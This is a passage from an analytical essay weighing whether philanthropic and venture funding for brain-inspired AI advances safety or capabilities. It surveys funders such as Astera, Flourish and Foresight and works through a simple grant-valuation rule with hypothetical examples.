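Someone who doubts that neuroscience contributed to attention but accepts that it contributed to interpretability gets a ratio of 2.3. Someone with the opposite opinions gets 8.3. Someone who doubts both gets 4.6 again, but with less than half as many total points. It is a coincidence that the two changes cancel so neatly, but consistent skepticism will generally shrink both totals and need not change the ratio much.

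The ratio also depends on how neuroscience is defined. If psychology doesn't count, TD learning drops out. With attention excluded and interpretability given full credit, that lowers the ratio from 2.3 to 1.4.

The ratios also depend on the relative weight given to safety and capability points. If one safety point counts as much as five capability points, the capability-to-safety ratio of 4.6 becomes 0.92, and neuroscience has contributed slightly more to safety. The evidence about each method's origins can't settle that weighting, but it can help determine how much credit neuroscience should get for attention. One extra month of credit there would add nearly 17 points, almost as much as the total from convolutional networks. Bahdanau's account of designing the translation model suggests that neuroscience should get zero months of credit for attention.

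## Judging a funding claim

Those ratios all describe past work, such as convolutional networks and TD learning, which a new grant cannot speed up. The value of the next grant depends partly on what everyone else is funding, and since late 2025 philanthropists and investors have committed more than $2.5 billion to research that they link to the brain.

### Where the money goes

The biggest philanthropic commitment probably comes from the Astera Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised more than $1 billion over the next decade for "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any mental task people can. George worked at Vicarious and then Google DeepMind before joining Astera to lead the effort.

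Astera's aims include both capabilities and safety. McCaleb complains that today's AI learns inefficiently and plans badly, and that nobody knows how to keep its goals aligned with human values in new circumstances. But Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists six research problems, on learning, rewards, planning, reasoning, models of the world and data efficiency. None of them is a safety problem, and the team measures its progress on tasks where people still do much better than AI.

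McCaleb expects brain-inspired systems to be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". That might make them easier to predict. But if Byrnes is right that drives come from outside the cortex, a machine that copied only the cortex could think like a person without caring about anyone.

Astera (2025) also committed more than $600 million over a decade to a neuroscience program led by Doris Tsao, known for research on how the brain recognizes faces. Tsao's team will look for the basic units from which the brain builds its picture of the world, then test its theory by writing patterns of activity into brains. Astera hopes the work will lead to new kinds of AI, a theory of conscious experience, and medical devices such as a visual prosthesis for blind people. Astera doesn't say whether the $600 million is part of the billion.

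Funding claims about companies are easier to judge. Flourish raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Its founders, the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, want to build AI that uses less than a tenth of the power of existing AI and keeps learning on people's own devices. They are equipping a laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be important for processing information.

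Cheaper computation would count as a capability, as with neuromorphic chips. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* estimates that halving the energy needed to run trained models could save a large cloud company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also reports that electricity limits how fast these companies can expand, so they would probably use much of the saving to run more AI.

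Flapping Airplanes, a research company in San Francisco, raised $180 million in January 2026. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it raised another $1 billion in October. The founders want to train AI with much less data and computing power, and eventually to sell their technology to other AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, they estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models.

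Flapping Airplanes is only loosely connected to neuroscience. The investment firm Sequoia backed the company to build models inspired by "the data efficiency of biology", according to Cahn's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*. Index Ventures gives a similar reason in *Taking Flight*, and neither investor mentions safety. But by October the team was also rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, work that doesn't require any knowledge of brains.

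Academic plans lean towards capabilities too. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda drawn up after a US National Science Foundation workshop, proposes using principles from neuroscience to close three "capability gaps": AI can't deal with the physical world, its learning is brittle, and it wastes energy and data. Fixing the brittleness would also help safety.

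Much less money goes to projects that funders present mainly as safety work. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage science, invites proposals for using brain research to make AI safer and brain-computer interfaces to help people keep up with AI. According to its *Fund the science and technology of the future*, its AI safety grants have totalled $2–5 million a year since August 2023, with individual grants of $10,000 to $100,000. The institute's *New AI grantees xhope course AI x bio workshop* lists neurotechnology as one of four areas that share about $5 million a year.

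Even this small amount of funding has a mixed aim. Foresight wants "lo-fi" brain emulations, which reproduce some of what a human mind does without copying the brain in detail. These resemble the partial emulations that Benson-Tilsen considers harmful.

The Amaranth Foundation, which led the safety roadmap, supports research on aging as well as neuroscience. Mineault and colleagues recommend five large projects suited to a national laboratory or a well-funded startup, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex and a set of virtual animals that might pass the embodied Turing test, a capabilities milestone. They leave better interpretability tools, and training on brain data for robustness, to ordinary academic research, so the projects that most need a big funder have the least direct safety benefits.

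For a rough comparison, suppose the two companies take five years to spend what they raised in 2026, and that a quarter of Foresight's $5 million goes to neurotechnology. The table leaves out Amaranth, whose grants cover much besides AI.

| Money | Per year | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | $236 million | Capabilities |
| Flourish | $100 million | Capabilities |
| Astera, AI | $100 million | Mixed, mostly capabilities |
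| Astera, neuroscience | $60 million | Basic science, with uses in AI and medicine |
| Foresight, neurotechnology | $1.25 million | Mixed, mostly safety |

On these assumptions, the two companies spend about 270 times as much as Foresight.

### What one more grant changes

This imbalance makes NeuroAI as a whole look bad for safety, but it can make an extra safety grant look better. Suppose progress towards each goal grows with the logarithm of yearly spending, so each doubling of spending produces the same amount of progress. Adding $1 million to the companies' $336 million advances capabilities by ln(337/336), or 0.003. Adding it to Foresight's $1.25 million advances safety by ln(2.25/1.25), or 0.59, about 200 times as much. Real research progresses less smoothly than this, and a given amount of progress may be worth less in safety than in capabilities.

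Private money can reduce or increase the harm a grant does. If Flourish would have made a discovery about cortical columns anyway, a grant for the same discovery speeds up capabilities only by the time Flourish would have taken to catch up. If no company would have made the discovery, private money increases the harm, because companies now have the staff and computers to turn a published idea into a product within months. A funder therefore needs to know whether companies would do the work themselves or only use the results.

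It also isn't certain that safety work lacks money. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an announcement by a grantmaker for AI safety and related causes, predicts that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that too few organizations will be able to use it. If that is right, a grant that gets a good neuroscience laboratory to work on safety could be worth more than the same sum given to a safety group already hiring as fast as it can. But the laboratory would have to change its research, not just describe it differently.

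### Five questions for a proposal

A funder can get a long way by asking the applicants these questions:

1. **Which safety problem does it address?** A good answer names a failure and a measurement that would show improvement. "More humanlike AI" is neither.
2. **Would the result be useful to someone who wants only capabilities?** If Flourish would gladly hire the team to do the same work, the answer is yes. Where a benchmark exists, the correlation test of Ren and colleagues can help.
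3. **Would others fund it anyway?** This needs separate answers for the safety benefit and the capability benefit, since different people may want them.
4. **Will it arrive in time?** The applicants should include the time needed to turn a finding about the brain into something an AI developer can use.
5. **Could the same money do more in safety research without neuroscience?** The comparison should be with the best alternative, such as adversarial training or ordinary probes.

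The answers feed into a simple rule:

value = ΔS − λΔC

Here ΔS is how many days earlier a protection arrives with the grant than without it, and ΔC is the same measure for a dangerous capability. The weight λ is how many days of earlier protection make up for one day of earlier capability. With λ = 1, the rule is the same as requiring the exposed period to shrink. Someone who thinks faster AI is good in itself, as Cahn seems to, would use a negative λ.

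A grant breaks even when λ = ΔS/ΔC, and it does net harm at any higher λ.

### Working through two grants

Two hypothetical grants cost the same. One pays a laboratory to record how synapses in the mouse cortex change during learning, in the hope of finding a learning rule that makes networks more robust. The rule might also let networks learn from less data. The other grant pays neuroscientists to adapt their methods to inspect language models, starting with dynamical systems analysis, which studies how activity changes over time. Mineault and colleagues say AI researchers have seldom used it.

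| | Cortical learning rules | Inspection tools |
|---|---|---|
| Days of protection, if it works | 10 | 20 |
| Days of capability, if it works | 40 | 4 |
| Share of the protection that others wouldn't supply | 80% | 50% |
| Share of the capability that others wouldn't supply | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of working in time | 25% | 80% |
| ΔS | 2 | 8 |
| ΔC | 5 | 1.6 |
| Break-even λ | 0.4 | 5 |

For the cortical grant, ΔC is 40 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5. At λ = 1, the grant is worth 2 − 5 = −3, while the inspection grant is worth 8 − 1.6 = 6.4. A funder who doesn't mind speeding up AI (λ = 0) should still prefer the inspection grant, which is then worth 8 compared with 2 for the cortical grant. The cortical grant is worth more only if λ is below about −1.8, which means the funder wants faster capabilities.

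Whether the cortical grant passes depends heavily on what companies are doing. If they would supply 90% of the grant's capability benefit anyway, ΔC falls to 40 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1 and the break-even λ rises from 0.4 to 2, so the grant passes at λ = 1. This is the strongest argument for funding research on the cortex, but the applicants would need to show that companies are close to the same result.

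The chance that the research works in time multiplies ΔS and ΔC equally, so it does not change the break-even point, but it does affect the size of a grant's value and therefore which grant a funder should choose.

A λ of 1 may be too low for a discovery that speeds up AI in general. Suppose people need ten different protections, each equally important. A learning rule that brings powerful AI forward by a day adds a day of exposure for all ten, while most grants bring forward only one of them. The right λ would then be 10, and even the inspection grant would fail, at 8 − 16 = −8. But a lower λ would be reasonable for the inspection grant, because its side effects may be narrower. Better inspection would mostly encourage companies to give AI agents more freedom, which would not necessarily make the next generation of models arrive sooner.

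Passing this test isn't enough to justify a grant. If spending the same money on ordinary probes gave ΔS = 10 and ΔC = 1.6, the probes would beat the inspection grant at every λ. The neuroscientists would have to explain why their methods should do better than the simple ones that have often beaten sparse autoencoders. There are plenty of alternatives. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, announced the first 60 awards of its Alignment Project along with a total of £27 million for alignment research.

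### Arriving in time

The roadmap's figures on recording are discouraging, and AI compute has grown even faster than the doubling every 6 to 10 months that Mineault and colleagues assumed. The research group Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computing power used to train the leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. The number of neurons that electrodes can record doubles every 5.2 years, so training compute doubles twelve times as often.

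Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports slower growth in the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter, which has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

| | Doubling time | Growth in 5.2 years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | 2 times | 17 years |
| The same, at the rate the roadmap hopes for | 2 years | 6 times | 6.6 years |
| Neurons recorded with imaging | 1.6 years | 9.5 times | 5.3 years |
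| AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 120 times | 2.5 years |
| Compute for training leading language models | 5.2 months | 4,100 times | 1.4 years |

The two-year doubling time for electrodes is a goal that Mineault and colleagues consider feasible with enough money and a concerted effort.

The table's last column is more useful than a comparison of neurons with computing power, which are different things. A safety project needs only enough data for its own purpose. A project that needs ten times as many neurons as electrodes can record now would wait 17 years at the current rate. Raising the accuracy of a digital twin's shared core from 50% to 80% might take 10,000 times as much data. Imaging would need about 21 years to supply that much if growth came only from recording more neurons at once. Longer recordings and data pooled from many animals would shorten the wait, but probably not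 to a few years.

Mineault and colleagues described their five large projects as good targets for the next seven years, or until about 2031. A funder who expects powerful AI before then should prefer work that can start with existing data and methods. The inspection grant is an example, because researchers can already record everything inside an AI model.

### Could AI speed up neuroscience?

Supporters can reply that these trends describe neuroscience done without much help from AI. Mineault and colleagues themselves used a language model to sort 44,000 abstracts when they estimated the recording trends. Epoch AI reports that 17% of biology preprints now acknowledge using language models.

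How much this helps depends on how much of a project AI can speed up. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times faster, the project takes

(1 − f) + f/k

of its original time. Suppose half of a ten-year project is analysis and AI makes that half ten times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time, or 5.5 years. Even instant analysis would leave five years of surgery, recording and waiting for animals to learn. Better AI could also design better experiments and instruments, so the slow half might shrink too, but mice will still take time to grow up.

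The same AI also speeds up AI research, which has fewer slow steps of this kind. So the reply works only if there is a period when AI is good enough to transform neuroscience and people can still use the results to make more dangerous systems safe. If a funder expects such a period, it makes sense to pay for the slow laboratory work now and leave most of the analysis for later. This reasoning supports collecting data on the hypothalamus more than it supports developing another theory of the cortex.

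### Do medical benefits settle it?

Another reply is that brain research is worth funding even if it does nothing for AI safety. Mineault and colleagues point out that better recording tools would speed up neuroscience and help bring neurotechnology to patients. This is true, and a funder who cares about patients can add a medical benefit M to the rule:

value = ΔS + M − λΔC

But M still has to outweigh ΔC in the funder's own judgement, and it has to exclude whatever medical funders would have paid for anyway. If most of a proposal's value comes from M, it should compete with other medical research, and an AI safety fund is probably the wrong place to send it. The project's priorities might also change after the grant. A team that has to choose between recording from a brain region important for Parkinson's disease and one that might explain social drives will tend to choose the one its other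 funders want.

### Withholding some of the results

A funder might ask grantees to publish only some of their findings, hoping to keep the safety benefit without advancing capabilities. Astera has chosen the opposite policy, and its neuroscience program will share results outside journals to release them faster. McCaleb thinks that distributed work across the field serves progress on AGI better than "locking insights away". Open publication makes sense for someone who wants AGI sooner and believes that the brain will make it safer. But if λ is positive, it also increases the harm from any finding that mostly helps capabilities.

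Suppose that withholding details cuts each hypothetical grant's effect on capabilities by 80% but halves its effect on safety, because fewer people can use the work.

| Grant | Policy | ΔS | ΔC | Value at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical learning rules | Publish | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Cortical learning rules | Withhold | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inspection tools | Publish | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Inspection tools | Withhold | 4 | 0.32 | 3.68 |

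Withholding only raises the cortical grant's net value from negative to zero. For the inspection tools, it loses much of their value and would be worthwhile only if λ were above about 3.1. A grant that needs secrecy to be acceptable is usually not a very good safety grant.

Stopping 80% is also optimistic. A learning rule that makes networks more robust may also make them learn faster, in which case the team can't publish the rule for its robustness and keep the faster learning secret. People also change jobs and take what they know with them. George and the colleague who leads his research both came to Astera from Google DeepMind, and Reardon worked at Meta before starting Flourish. University researchers need publications for their careers. Even a rumour that something works can be enough to make a rival company look for it.

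Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Zhang and colleagues tested the multi-resolution vision defence using its public code, and Fort could correct their first attack because they had published it. If both teams had kept their work private, people might have gone on trusting a defence that didn't work.

Withholding therefore seems most useful for a narrow class of findings, such as an unexpected efficiency trick that turns up during safety work and isn't needed to check or use the safety result. The funder and the team should agree before the work starts on who will decide whether to withhold such findings, because everyone involved has a reason to publish a promising result once it exists.
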